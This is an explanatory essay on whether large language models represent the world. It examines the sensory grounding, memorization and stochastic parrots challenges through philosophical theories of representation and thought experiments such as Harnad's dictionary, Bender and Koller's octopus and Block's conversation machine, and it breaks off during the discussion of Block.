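# Sensory grounding, memorization and stochastic parrots: three challenges to the claim that language models represent the world

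## What it means for a language model to represent something, and what the three challenges deny

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and can answer questions about geography, medicine and most other subjects that people write about. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the models represent the world, meaning whether they have internal states that are about things in the world and can be right or wrong about them.

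Skeptics have given three main reasons to think that language models do not represent the world: the models have no senses, they only memorize, and their training taught them only to predict words. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (circulated in 2024, published in 2026) that each reason relies on a different requirement for representation. Whether they are right depends on how the models work and on what representation is.

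### How a language model works

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In "The cat sat on the", the first vector for "cat" reflects only that token, not the word before it.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention updates the vector for a token with information from that token and the ones before it. For example, the vector for "sat" may come to encode that "cat" is the subject. A small network in the same layer then refines the result. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to assign a probability to every possible next token, such as a high one for "mat" and a low one for "aardvark". To produce a longer text, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

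A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it processes any input. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text, including the changing vectors just described. Goldstein and Levinstein locate representation in the activations. On their view, the weights are more like what a person knows while asleep, and the activations are more like what the person is currently thinking.

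Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model receives the beginning of an existing text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After enough of this, a model given the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" will give "way" a high probability. Post-training then rewards answers for being helpful, accurate or correct in a way that can be checked. People or other AI systems may rate the answers.

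Goldstein and Levinstein grant some grounds for skepticism. Pre-training rewards plausible continuations and does not directly reward truth. A text-only model has vectors for "rainbow" and "hammer" but has never seen a rainbow or handled a hammer. The preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), went further and described the later phase of training as teaching models "to tell people what they want to hear". The published version drops that remark and notes instead that post-training adds other rewards. The change bears on the third challenge because rewarding correct answers puts different pressure on a model than rewarding pleasing ones.

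### Representation and the possibility of error

In machine learning, a representation is any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. Every language model has many representations in this sense, and no skeptic needs to deny it. The philosophical sense is more demanding. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a state usually needs to both track some feature of the world and play the right kind of role in the system that has it.

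The easiest way to tell whether something represents the world or only correlates with it is to ask whether it could be wrong. A street map that shows a bridge where there is none is wrong. A puddle's depth varies with the rain, so an observer could use it to estimate how much fell overnight. If a burst pipe had filled the puddle, the error would be in the observer's estimate and not in the puddle.

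A representation is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is either the thing it is about, such as a bridge, or what it represents as true, such as that a bridge crosses the river at this point. Goldstein and Levinstein mostly ask about the second kind of content. They want to know whether activations have truth conditions, that is, whether the way the world is makes them true or false.

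It is hard to explain how a physical state could be wrong. The theory that a state represents whatever causes it leaves no room for error. In an example from Landau and Keren, seeing a dog produces a certain activation in a person's brain, and one evening, in poor light, a horse produces the same activation. We would ordinarily say that the person mistook the horse for a dog. But if the activation represents whatever causes it, it represented "dogs or horses in poor light" all along, so it was correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the state's content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

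A related difficulty is deciding which of its causes an activation represents. The dog causes the activation, but so do the light it reflects and the image on the retina, so we need a reason to say that the activation is about the dog and not the light. The same problem arises for language models. An activation that regularly occurs when a text is about Paris correlates with the city, but also with the word "Paris" and with a certain style of travel writing. A skeptic can therefore accept every correlation that researchers find between activations and the world and still hold that the activations are about words.

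One influential reply is that the brain state represents dogs because its function is to indicate dogs, so it malfunctions when a horse triggers it. Landau and Keren think an account of this kind is needed, and they add that a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it as well as on what produces it.

### Meaningful text, understanding and consciousness

The question about internal states is easy to confuse with three others.

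Whether a model's output has meaning is a separate question from whether the model represents anything. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but the person clearly has beliefs. Conversely, some philosophers have argued that a model's words can refer to things simply because the model is part of a community of language users, whatever is or is not going on inside it.

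Understanding usually requires more than representation. A child who has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia correctly represents that fact, but may understand almost nothing about capitals. So evidence that a model represents something would not show that the model understands it.

Consciousness is the hardest of the three to set aside. Goldstein and Levinstein consider only naturalistic theories, which explain representation by physical processes. Some philosophers reject all such theories and hold that representation is a basic feature of minds with no further explanation, or that it depends on conscious experience. Someone who takes the second view could accept all the experimental evidence about language models but argue that they represent nothing because they are not conscious.

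### Five conditions on representation

Naturalistic theories disagree about what makes a physical state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from these theories and argue that language models meet each one. Because the theories compete, a state might meet one condition and fail another.

**Carrying information.** Smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1981 that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. Information theory has a standard measure for this, called mutual information:

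I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average uncertainty about X in bits. If X is a yes-or-no matter with probability p of yes, H(X) equals −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The mutual information is therefore the amount of uncertainty about X that Y removes.

In an invented example, a campsite has a fire on 50 of 100 evenings. Smoke hangs over the site on 45 of those 50 evenings, and on 5 of the evenings without a fire, when somebody runs an old diesel engine. X is whether there is a fire, and Y is whether there is smoke.

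- Someone who has not looked at the sky faces even odds, so H(X) = 1 bit.
- On the 50 smoky evenings the probability of fire is 45/50 = 0.9, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.
- On the 50 clear evenings the probability of fire is 5/50 = 0.1, which leaves the same 0.47 bits.
- So H(X|Y) ≈ 0.47, and I(X;Y) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The score would be 0 if smoke were unrelated to fire, and 1 if smoke appeared on exactly the evenings with a fire.

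Philosophers disagree about how strongly a state must indicate something to carry information about it. For Dretske, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if the probability of fire, given that state and suitable background conditions, is 1. The campsite smoke fails that test because it could come from the diesel engine. Others require only that the state raise the probability of fire, which the smoke does, from 0.5 to 0.9.

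The formula also shows why information alone is a weak basis for representation. Mutual information measures how closely two things go together, but it does not determine what either is about. It is the same if X and Y change places, so fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, whereas a map is about a town without the town being about the map. It is also still 0.53 bits if smoke appears on 5 of the evenings with a fire and 45 of the evenings without. Nothing in the measure corresponds to a mistake either, since the diesel evenings lower the figure without making the smoke wrong.

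**Causing behaviour.** A thermometer and a thermostat both carry information about a room's temperature, but only the thermostat turns on the heating. Fodor required a genuine representation to cause behaviour in this way. Researchers may find information in a model's activations that the model never uses, so they edit the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

**Supporting familiar patterns of reasoning.** Fodor thought that the effects of representations must follow the patterns by which people ordinarily explain one another. For example, someone who believes that the shop shuts at six, and that it is now half past, will conclude that the shop is shut and stay at home. If a neighbour mentions that it stays open late on Thursdays, they will work out what day it is. For language models, Goldstein and Levinstein connect this condition with world models, which are internal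 states that track the objects and rules of a domain consistently enough to answer new questions about it.

**Matching structure.** The distances between marks on a map correspond to the distances between the places they stand for. Structural theories treat this kind of correspondence as central to representation. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that it may not be sufficient. Several things can share one structure, and the match alone does not determine which of them a state is about. An unlabelled map of one island would fit another island of the same shape equally well.

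According to teleosemantics, a family of theories, what a state represents depends on what it was selected to do. For example, toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection preserved these states because toads that had them caught more flies. On these theories, the states represent such objects because of that history. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a comparable kind of selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error.

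Several of these conditions come in degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent, and there may be no fact about exactly how closely a system's processing has to resemble human reasoning before it counts. Here they claim only that language models meet the conditions to a higher degree than the vacuum cleaner does. That seems a reasonable way to argue, though it means the question of whether a model represents the world may sometimes have no yes-or-no answer.

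### The three challenges

According to the sensory grounding challenge, a model that receives only text has no connection to the things the text is about, so it cannot represent them. In the classic source, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. The meanings in such a system would be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020, with a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages. Goldstein and Levinstein take the challenge to rest on the condition that an internal state must be causally connected, in the right way, to what it represents.

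According to the memorization challenge, a model merely stores examples and answers and extends them to new prompts with shallow rules, so there is no need to credit it with representations. This resembles the older look-up objection. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. At each turn it finds a conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the memorization challenge is right, models fail the reasoning condition, which requires internal states to support reasoning that holds up across new and altered cases.

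The stochastic parrots challenge is that training rewarded a model only for predicting the next word, so none of its internal states has the function of tracking the world. The name comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, 2021), where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, with no reference to meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein read this as an appeal to a function condition, which requires that internal states have the function of tracking the world because training or evolution selected them for it.

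Goldstein and Levinstein, not the skeptics, reconstructed the challenges by pairing them with these conditions. Each of the original arguments had a somewhat different target.

Harnad was writing about symbolic models of the mind, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules according to their shapes. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed them as part of the solution because they could learn which features of sensory input identify a horse. His worry therefore does not apply directly to text-only language models, which are neural networks, but it still carries over because they lack the sensory input that his proposed networks would have received.

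Block argued that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on how the system produces the behaviour. His example of memorization was a person who knows only English but has learned a stock of Chinese replies by heart. The modern memorization challenge applies the same idea to representation.

The gap is widest for Bender and Gebru. Their passage on parrots is about generated text and why readers find it coherent, and it does not mention selected functions. They write that such text is not based on any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of what the reader is thinking. Elsewhere in the paper they argue that the training data consist only of linguistic form, so the models have no access to meaning. That argument belongs with the sensory grounding challenge, and the denial of any model of the world is close to the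 reasoning condition. An answer to the function version of the challenge would therefore not address much of their paper.

The three conditions also match the list of five less closely than Goldstein and Levinstein suggest. The reasoning and function conditions are on the list, but the causal condition is not, at least not in the same form. It concerns how the world affects the model's internal state, whereas the causal item on the list concerns how the internal state affects behaviour, so a model could easily meet one without meeting the other.

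The reconstruction clearly shows how much each challenge depends on a theory of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if representing something only meant carrying information about it, memorization would be no objection, because a stored answer carries information too. Memorization is an objection only for someone who thinks that representation requires robust reasoning.

### Why the answer matters

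People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires, and they increasingly talk about chatbots in the same way. Nearly every theory of belief and desire explains them in terms of internal representations, dispositions to act, or both. On many of these theories, if language models represent nothing, as the skeptics claim, then talk of what a chatbot believes is at best a metaphor. Showing that the models do represent something would not be enough to establish that they have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the models represent the world but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires, largely because it is unclear whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

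Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, give internal states less weight. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does, and that its inner workings are not directly relevant. On their view, even if the skeptics about representation were right, that would settle little about whether language models have beliefs and desires.

The question also matters for AI safety, because the fear that a system will pursue goals that conflict with human ones assumes that it can have goals and some view of how to reach them. It matters for moral standing too, because on one account of well-being, harming a being means frustrating its desires, so a system that cannot have desires cannot be harmed in that way. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that moral standing may require more than desires, and that it may also require consciousness.

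## The sensory grounding argument and the causal connection it requires

A text-only model, one trained without images, sound or action, has never received anything except text. The sensory grounding argument moves from that fact to the conclusion that the model's internal states are not about the world:

1. An internal state represents a thing only if the right kind of causal connection links the two.
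2. The right kind of connection runs through the senses, or through sensing and acting together.
3. A text-only model has no senses.
4. Therefore its internal states do not represent the things that its text is about.

Few people dispute the third premise, so most of the debate is about the second. Critics usually reply that text can supply the right kind of connection. Much of the argument's appeal comes from two thought experiments, one about a dictionary and one about an octopus.

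### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad gave two versions of the Chinese dictionary example. In the first, someone tries to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. Harnad thought this difficult but possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes in much the same way. They succeeded because they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. In the second version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought this learner could never learn Chinese, and that a purely symbolic program is in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is how the program's symbols could mean anything to the program itself.

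The standard view in 1990 was that symbols get their meaning once the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad objected that this leaves almost everything unexplained, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of cognition. He proposed starting with the senses. The shapes that horses cast on the retina let a person tell one horse from another. From many such shapes, the person learns to detect the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" then names whatever the person picks out by those features. New words can be defined by combining words that are already grounded in this way.

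Bender and Koller (2020) moved the problem from dictionaries to conversation in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps into the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will respond to whatever A types. It may even notice that some words are more or less interchangeable. But O has never seen the objects the words stand for, so if it were shown a coconut and a mango, it could not tell which one is the coconut.

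One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mainly social and any coherent reply will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how B's attempt went. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot try the instructions out. It answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may well accept this, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if A survived long enough.

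Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early language model, the bear question, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" This evidence is weaker now because newer models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect.

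Bender and Koller's main claim would hold even if O were never caught. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, and these intents are about things outside language. Someone who sees only the expressions, however many, is missing one side of the relation. Bender and Koller give two smaller examples. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when run, and then has to produce a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They agree that these tests are unfair and use them to show that the training data lack what the model would need to pass.

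They also concede that code on GitHub, their first example, includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. This may concede more than they intended. Ordinary text also contains many records of what happened when somebody tried something, such as recipes followed by complaints about how the cake turned out. If unit tests provide some grounding for code, it is not obvious why such records provide none for English.

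### Five senses of grounding

Researchers have used the word "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which they illustrate with a representation of dogs:

- **Referential grounding** is the link between the representation and dogs themselves.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** links it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a mental image of a dog.
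- **Relational grounding** links it to other representations of the same kind, such as those for "pet" and "furry".
- **Communicative grounding** is what two speakers achieve when they adjust to each other until both use "dog" in the same way.
- **Epistemic grounding** links it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Only referential grounding connects a representation to actual dogs. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves open what makes the second one about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding could solve the problem, though they allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. Referential grounding is also the only kind that bears directly on whether a model's activations represent the world, because a representation has to be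 about something.

Coelho Mollo and Millière count Harnad's own solution as sensorimotor grounding and reject it for this reason, which is not entirely fair to him. Harnad described the connection between his feature detectors and the objects they pick out as "purely causal", running from the horse to the eye and on to the detector. So he offered a link to the horse itself as well as to an image of one. He disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about whether such a link has to go through the senses.

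### Causal theories of content

One reason to think that representation needs a causal connection is that resemblance alone does not determine what is represented. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a photograph of the twin who was in front of the camera. Resemblance also runs in both directions, while representation usually does not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. The philosopher Dennis Stampe helped to bring out this second defect in 1977. Mutual information shares it because mutual information is also symmetric.

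A simple causal theory cannot account for error, such as the earlier case of a horse mistaken for a dog in poor light. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two attempts to solve this problem. Stampe proposed that a state represents whatever it would be causally correlated with under optimal conditions, meaning the biologically normal conditions in which the mechanisms that produce the state work well. Poor light is not optimal for recognizing animals, so the state that the horse produced still represents a dog, and the person has made a mistake.

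Fodor's solution, asymmetric dependence, does not appeal to normal conditions. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", but so do cleverly painted mules. If zebras stopped having this effect, the painted mules would stop having it too, because they fool people only by looking like zebras. If people instead learned to spot the paint, the mules would no longer have the effect, but zebras still would. The link with mules depends on the link with zebras and not the other way round, so the thought is about zebras, and the thoughts that mules cause are errors.

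Fodor's test is awkward for the claim that a text-only model represents the world. Suppose a certain activation occurs whenever the input is about cats. Cats cause it only through words such as "cat", so if the word stopped causing the activation, cats would too. But if English speakers adopted a new word for cats tomorrow, the old word would still cause the activation in the trained model, even though cats no longer led anyone to write that word. The activation's link with cats seems to depend on its link with the word, and not the other way round, which suggests that the activation is about the word.

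Vision raises the same difficulty, because a cat affects the brain only through images on the retina. A natural answer is that no particular image is essential, since cats produce the same brain state through countless different images, and the cat is what those images have in common. A model might pass the test in a similar way if one activation responded to "cat", to *chat* in a French text and to a description of a purring animal that never names it. Experiments would have to show whether models have such activations.

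### Whether text can connect a model to the world

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a causal chain connects cats to a language model's activations. A person sees a cat and writes about it, the text becomes training data, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to predict the text, and a later prompt about cats produces an activation. They argue that even a simple causal theory therefore does not clearly rule out representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the world affects patterns in the text. Stories tend to relate events in the order in which they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and people put the nearer place first when they say "here and there". Which words occur together also reflects, to some extent, which things occur together.

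Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, object that the writers are connected to the world but the model is not. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by the arrows between their parts, to compare two ways of answering a question. In the first, a person consults written content and interprets it. In the second, a person writes a prompt, the model produces a string of tokens and the person interprets the string. The human side also has an arrow from people's situations directly to the world, which stands for experience, and the model's side has no such arrow. They conclude that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", but not that Paris is the capital of France. In their view, the model benefits from the writers' links to Paris without having such links itself.

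They connect this with hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that models sometimes produce. For a question asked in situation h, they call the model's answer sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_AI(h) is the set of propositions that people take from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable content. A hallucination is any proposition in P_AI(h) that is not in P_human(h). Floridi and colleagues think hallucinations are unavoidable because the model has no independent access to the world to check its answers against.

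The mathematics does not settle the matter, because Floridi and colleagues assume there is no arrow from the model to the world when they build their diagram. Their soundness test would apply just as well to a person answering from memory, who can also say things that no reliable source supports. Their slogan does not help much either, since people can possess what they inherit. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply persuasively that a model's dependence on people explains how its states come to be about things, and does not show that they are about nothing.

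Floridi and colleagues also hold that cameras and robot bodies would not solve the problem, because the system would still be processing digital data and would lack people's experience. But a camera's causal connection to a cat is about as direct as an eye's. If a model with a camera still has the problem, it must lack something other than a causal connection. Floridi and colleagues suggest that it lacks experience and membership in a community whose members answer for what they say. Those may be serious requirements, but they differ from the causal connection required by the first premise of the sensory grounding argument.

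A thing may not have to cause the states that represent it. In Stampe's example, a drop in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also causes a storm, so the reading can represent the storm without being its cause or its effect. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that any causal theory must accept several kinds of causal connection. Some text is related to the world in the same way as the barometer. An almanac printed in 2020 can give the date of an eclipse in 2040, because the motions of the earth and the moon determine the eclipse and also allowed astronomers to calculate its date. If indirect connections through text count at all, a model trained on the almanac could have an activation that represents that eclipse.

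A skeptic can reply that a barometer represents a storm only to the people who read it, much as the depth of a puddle shows an observer how much rain has fallen. It is also unclear why the reading represents the storm rather than the air pressure, which it tracks more closely. The causal connections alone do not explain this. The obvious explanation is that people make and use barometers to forecast the weather, which appeals to the barometer's use and function.

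Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, having learned about it from what others say and write. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is in a similar position, as one more link in that chain of communication. They add that people learn what a university is largely by taking part in social practices, not by direct contact with the buildings.

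Harnad's theory suggests that people can learn from testimony because experience has already given some of their words meaning, whereas a text-only model has no such experience. A person who reads about uranium already knows words such as "metal" and "heavy", which they learned partly by seeing and handling things. On this view, definitions can extend a vocabulary only if some words get their meaning in another way. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), a study of dictionaries, examines how many words a person must know by other means before definitions can supply the rest.

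That is a serious reply, and it is probably right about how people learn. It is less clear that a thought about uranium is about uranium *because* the thinker has handled other metals. Some philosophers of language think reference needs much less. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two such views. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the words a model receives are more than strings, because people have long used them to refer to things. Koch draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name keeps its reference as speakers pass it on, so a model could refer to Napoleon for the same reason a schoolchild can.

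Rhee accepts that such chains matter but worries that they explain too little about reference. A historical chain from the word "Paris" back to the city does not explain how a model selects what is relevant in context, such as when it must distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Rhee instead proposes a referential profile, the whole pattern of descriptions, inferences, corrections and social uses through which speakers come to refer to the same thing. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, whereas a model could have only a derivative profile, built in training from the traces that people's dealings with the world have left in language.

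Rhee's worry seems right about internal states. When a photocopier reproduces the word "Paris", the copy keeps the word's causal connection to the city, but nobody thinks the photocopier has internal states about Paris. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about the words a model produces, we would need a further argument to show that its activations represent anything.

Scientists learn about things too small to see by asking what would explain the patterns they observe. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a sufficiently capable octopus or language model could do the same with text. From an underwater version of Wikipedia, the octopus could guess what sort of writers and world would produce such articles. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence that models form explicit hypotheses, but they cite experiments in which small models developed internal states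 that matched the hidden process behind their training data.

Bender and Koller had ruled this out because O has no way to test its guesses about what A and B intend. That seems too strong, because O can use a guess to predict the next message and see whether the prediction comes true, which is at least a weak test.

A harder problem is that a hypothesis about catapults already represents catapults. If none of O's internal states represented anything, O could not form the hypothesis, so representation cannot begin with hypotheses. Perhaps O could start with something more abstract, such as the thought that something with a certain structure produces the messages. That would require the ideas of cause and structure, but no acquaintance with coconuts. The next question is whether any thinker could have even those ideas without senses.

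### Whether thinking requires senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that thinking does not require senses. He asks us to imagine a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. There have probably been no human pure thinkers, since a person born without any working senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think. But the sensory grounding argument applies to machines only if *every* possible thinker needs senses, and many philosophers have denied that. Even Aquinas, who held that human thought depends on the senses, believed that angels could think without them.

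Chalmers begins with arithmetic. We can apparently conceive of a being without senses that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that if something is conceivable in this way, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a specific reason not to. One possible reason he considers is that all concepts are partly made of sensory material. This is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two, and he thinks the evidence from psychology supports only the weaker claim that some concepts are like this. He gives similar replies to the views that all thought depends on the body or on the thinker's surroundings.

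A pure thinker could have concepts such as *cause*, *object* and *exists*, and could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts. But it could not fully grasp *red* or *loud*, and it probably could not think about Barack Obama, since nothing would connect it to him. At best it could think of him by description, as the person with such-and-such characteristics.

Language removes some of these limits. Chalmers next imagines a being that can also understand and produce text but has no other input. If it receives enough sentences about Obama, it can start to think about Obama, much as people do when they learn about someone from a newspaper. Chalmers holds that the linguistic community supplies the causal connection. The being would still have only a partial grasp of *red*, like a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white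 room.

Chalmers argues only that the lack of senses would not by itself prevent language models from thinking or referring. He does not claim that they are pure thinkers, and he leaves other objections aside. He pictures pure thinkers as conscious, so someone who believes that representation depends on consciousness could accept his conclusion without changing their mind about language models. A strict causal theorist would also ask what makes a pure thinker's state represent the number two, but numbers cause nothing, so they are a problem for causal theories of human thought as well.

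In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad still maintains that grounding requires the senses. He acknowledges that ChatGPT can do surprising things and that nobody fully understands how, but he denies that it understands what it produces. He suspects that language has regularities at very large scale that partly make up for what the model lacks. He suggests, for example, that across an enormous body of text, propositions come to resemble what they describe. This is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's idea that the world leaves an imprint on language, but Harnad draws a very different conclusion. He holds that grounding through words is parasitic on the direct grounding that comes from sensing and acting.

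In the preprint of the same article, *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad notes that people have much more direct grounding than they would need just to get definitions started. Very young children learn to sort things into kinds before they have any words, and animals do so without ever having them. Someone marooned alone on an island would have to learn by trial and error which mushrooms are safe to eat. Harnad would therefore test whether a machine could both act in the world as people do and converse like them.

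Harnad's conclusion is about understanding, which in his view includes what it feels like to understand something. A model could lack understanding in this sense and still have internal states that represent the world. His account of direct grounding bears on representation only if direct grounding is the only way to connect a state to its object, and the case of testimony makes that doubtful.

### What follows if any causal chain is enough

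The replies to the sensory grounding argument may make the causal condition for representation too easy to meet. For example, a causal chain leads from cats to reporters to newspapers to a spreadsheet that counts how often newspapers print the word "cat". If any causal chain is enough, however long, then the number in the spreadsheet meets the causal condition for representing cats, and so does almost anything else that people have made out of text.

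Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence. They call finding relations of this kind the easiest part of their task, since every effect carries information about its cause. The hard part is saying what else a state needs in order to represent something. They require that the system use the state because of the information it carries, and that the state have the function of carrying that information.

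Their example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Later stages of the brain use these neurons' activity to guide behaviour, and natural selection preserved the neurons because this helped, as with the toads. The Kanizsa triangle is a drawing in which people see the edges of a triangle that is not there. When it makes these neurons fire, they misrepresent, because they are failing to perform their function. The stochastic parrots challenge concerns whether training can give a language model's activations this kind of function.

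Skeptics could try to save the argument by being stricter about which causal connections count. Requiring direct contact would rule out most people's thoughts about uranium. Skeptics could instead require some sensory experience and allow testimony to build on it, as Harnad does, but then they would have to explain what the senses contribute that a long causal chain through text cannot. Floridi and colleagues try to explain this by appealing to experience and responsibility, which are not causal connections. Stampe's version of the causal theory has a related difficulty. It depends on the conditions in which a mechanism works well, and it is hard to say what those are without saying what the mechanism is for. So a causal condition strong enough to be useful already seems to include something like the function condition.

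The causal requirement does rule out some cases, though. Suppose that someone filled a network's weights with random numbers and, by coincidence, they exactly matched those of a trained model. The network would answer questions about Paris just as well as the trained model, but no causal chain would lead from Paris to its activations, so a causal theorist would deny that they were about the city.

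Causes can also determine *which* thing a state is about. Chalmers imagines two physically identical beings that know the world only through text. One is on Earth, and the other is on a planet where a different liquid fills the role of water and is also called "water". If they can refer to anything, the first refers to water and the second to the other liquid, because the texts they received trace back to different liquids. Similarly, the causal history of the photograph of the twin determines which twin it shows, but does not explain what makes something a picture.

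## The memorization argument and the robust reasoning it requires

According to the memorization argument, language models may answer questions correctly only by repeating what their training texts contain. A model could answer questions about Paris this way even though millions of texts causally connect it to the city. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this with a student who finds the answer key to a test online and copies it. The student's answers are right, but they are poor evidence of understanding.

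The memorization argument offers a rival explanation for the quality of a model's answers, from which people usually infer that the model represents the world. If stored text and shallow rules would produce the same answers, that inference fails, because the answers can be explained without representations. Removing the reason to think that a model represents the world takes less than proving that a text-only model cannot do so, which is what the sensory grounding argument is meant to prove. Millière and Buckner suggest treating the memorization explanation as a null hypothesis, just as psychologists who study animals try to explain a clever performance by reflexes or simple conditioning before they credit the animal with thought.

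The memorization hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorize a great deal. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of examples, even though researchers had assigned those labels at random. The labels followed no rule, so the networks must have memorized them. A network can therefore score perfectly on its training data without having learned anything general.

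This makes the argument better than the common complaint that a model "only does statistics", which Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. A piano only strikes strings with hammers, but it still produces harmony. The memorization argument avoids the fallacy because it is a specific claim about how a model produces its answers, which experiments can test for a given model.

### Four things a model might be doing

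The word "memorization" can mean different things. A model with *word-for-word storage* can reproduce a textbook page that contains "7 × 8 = 56", even if it cannot use the page for anything. A *look-up table* pairs inputs with outputs. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12.

*Heuristics* are narrow rules that each cover some cases. For example, an even number times any whole number is even, and 48 × 52 must be close to 50 × 50. With enough of these rules, a system could get many new products right, or nearly right, without multiplying. Long multiplication is a *general procedure* that works for any two whole numbers. Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, draws the same contrast with cannonballs dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Someone could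 time the fall from each floor and keep a table, or find a formula that also works for floors nobody has measured.

*SoK* (Hartmann et al., 2023), a survey of memorization in language models, uses the word more broadly still, to cover facts, writing styles, ideas and even algorithms. That definition suits a survey concerned with privacy and copyright, but the skeptic's argument would fail under it, because a model that had "memorized" the algorithm for long multiplication could multiply.

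### Block's machine and the limits of judging by behaviour

Block designed his conversation machine to refute a view, inspired by Alan Turing's test, that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The machine has that capacity because Block's imaginary programmers have worked out in advance what his Aunt Bertha would reply at every turn of every possible hour-long conversation. But Block argues that the machine is not intelligent, because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

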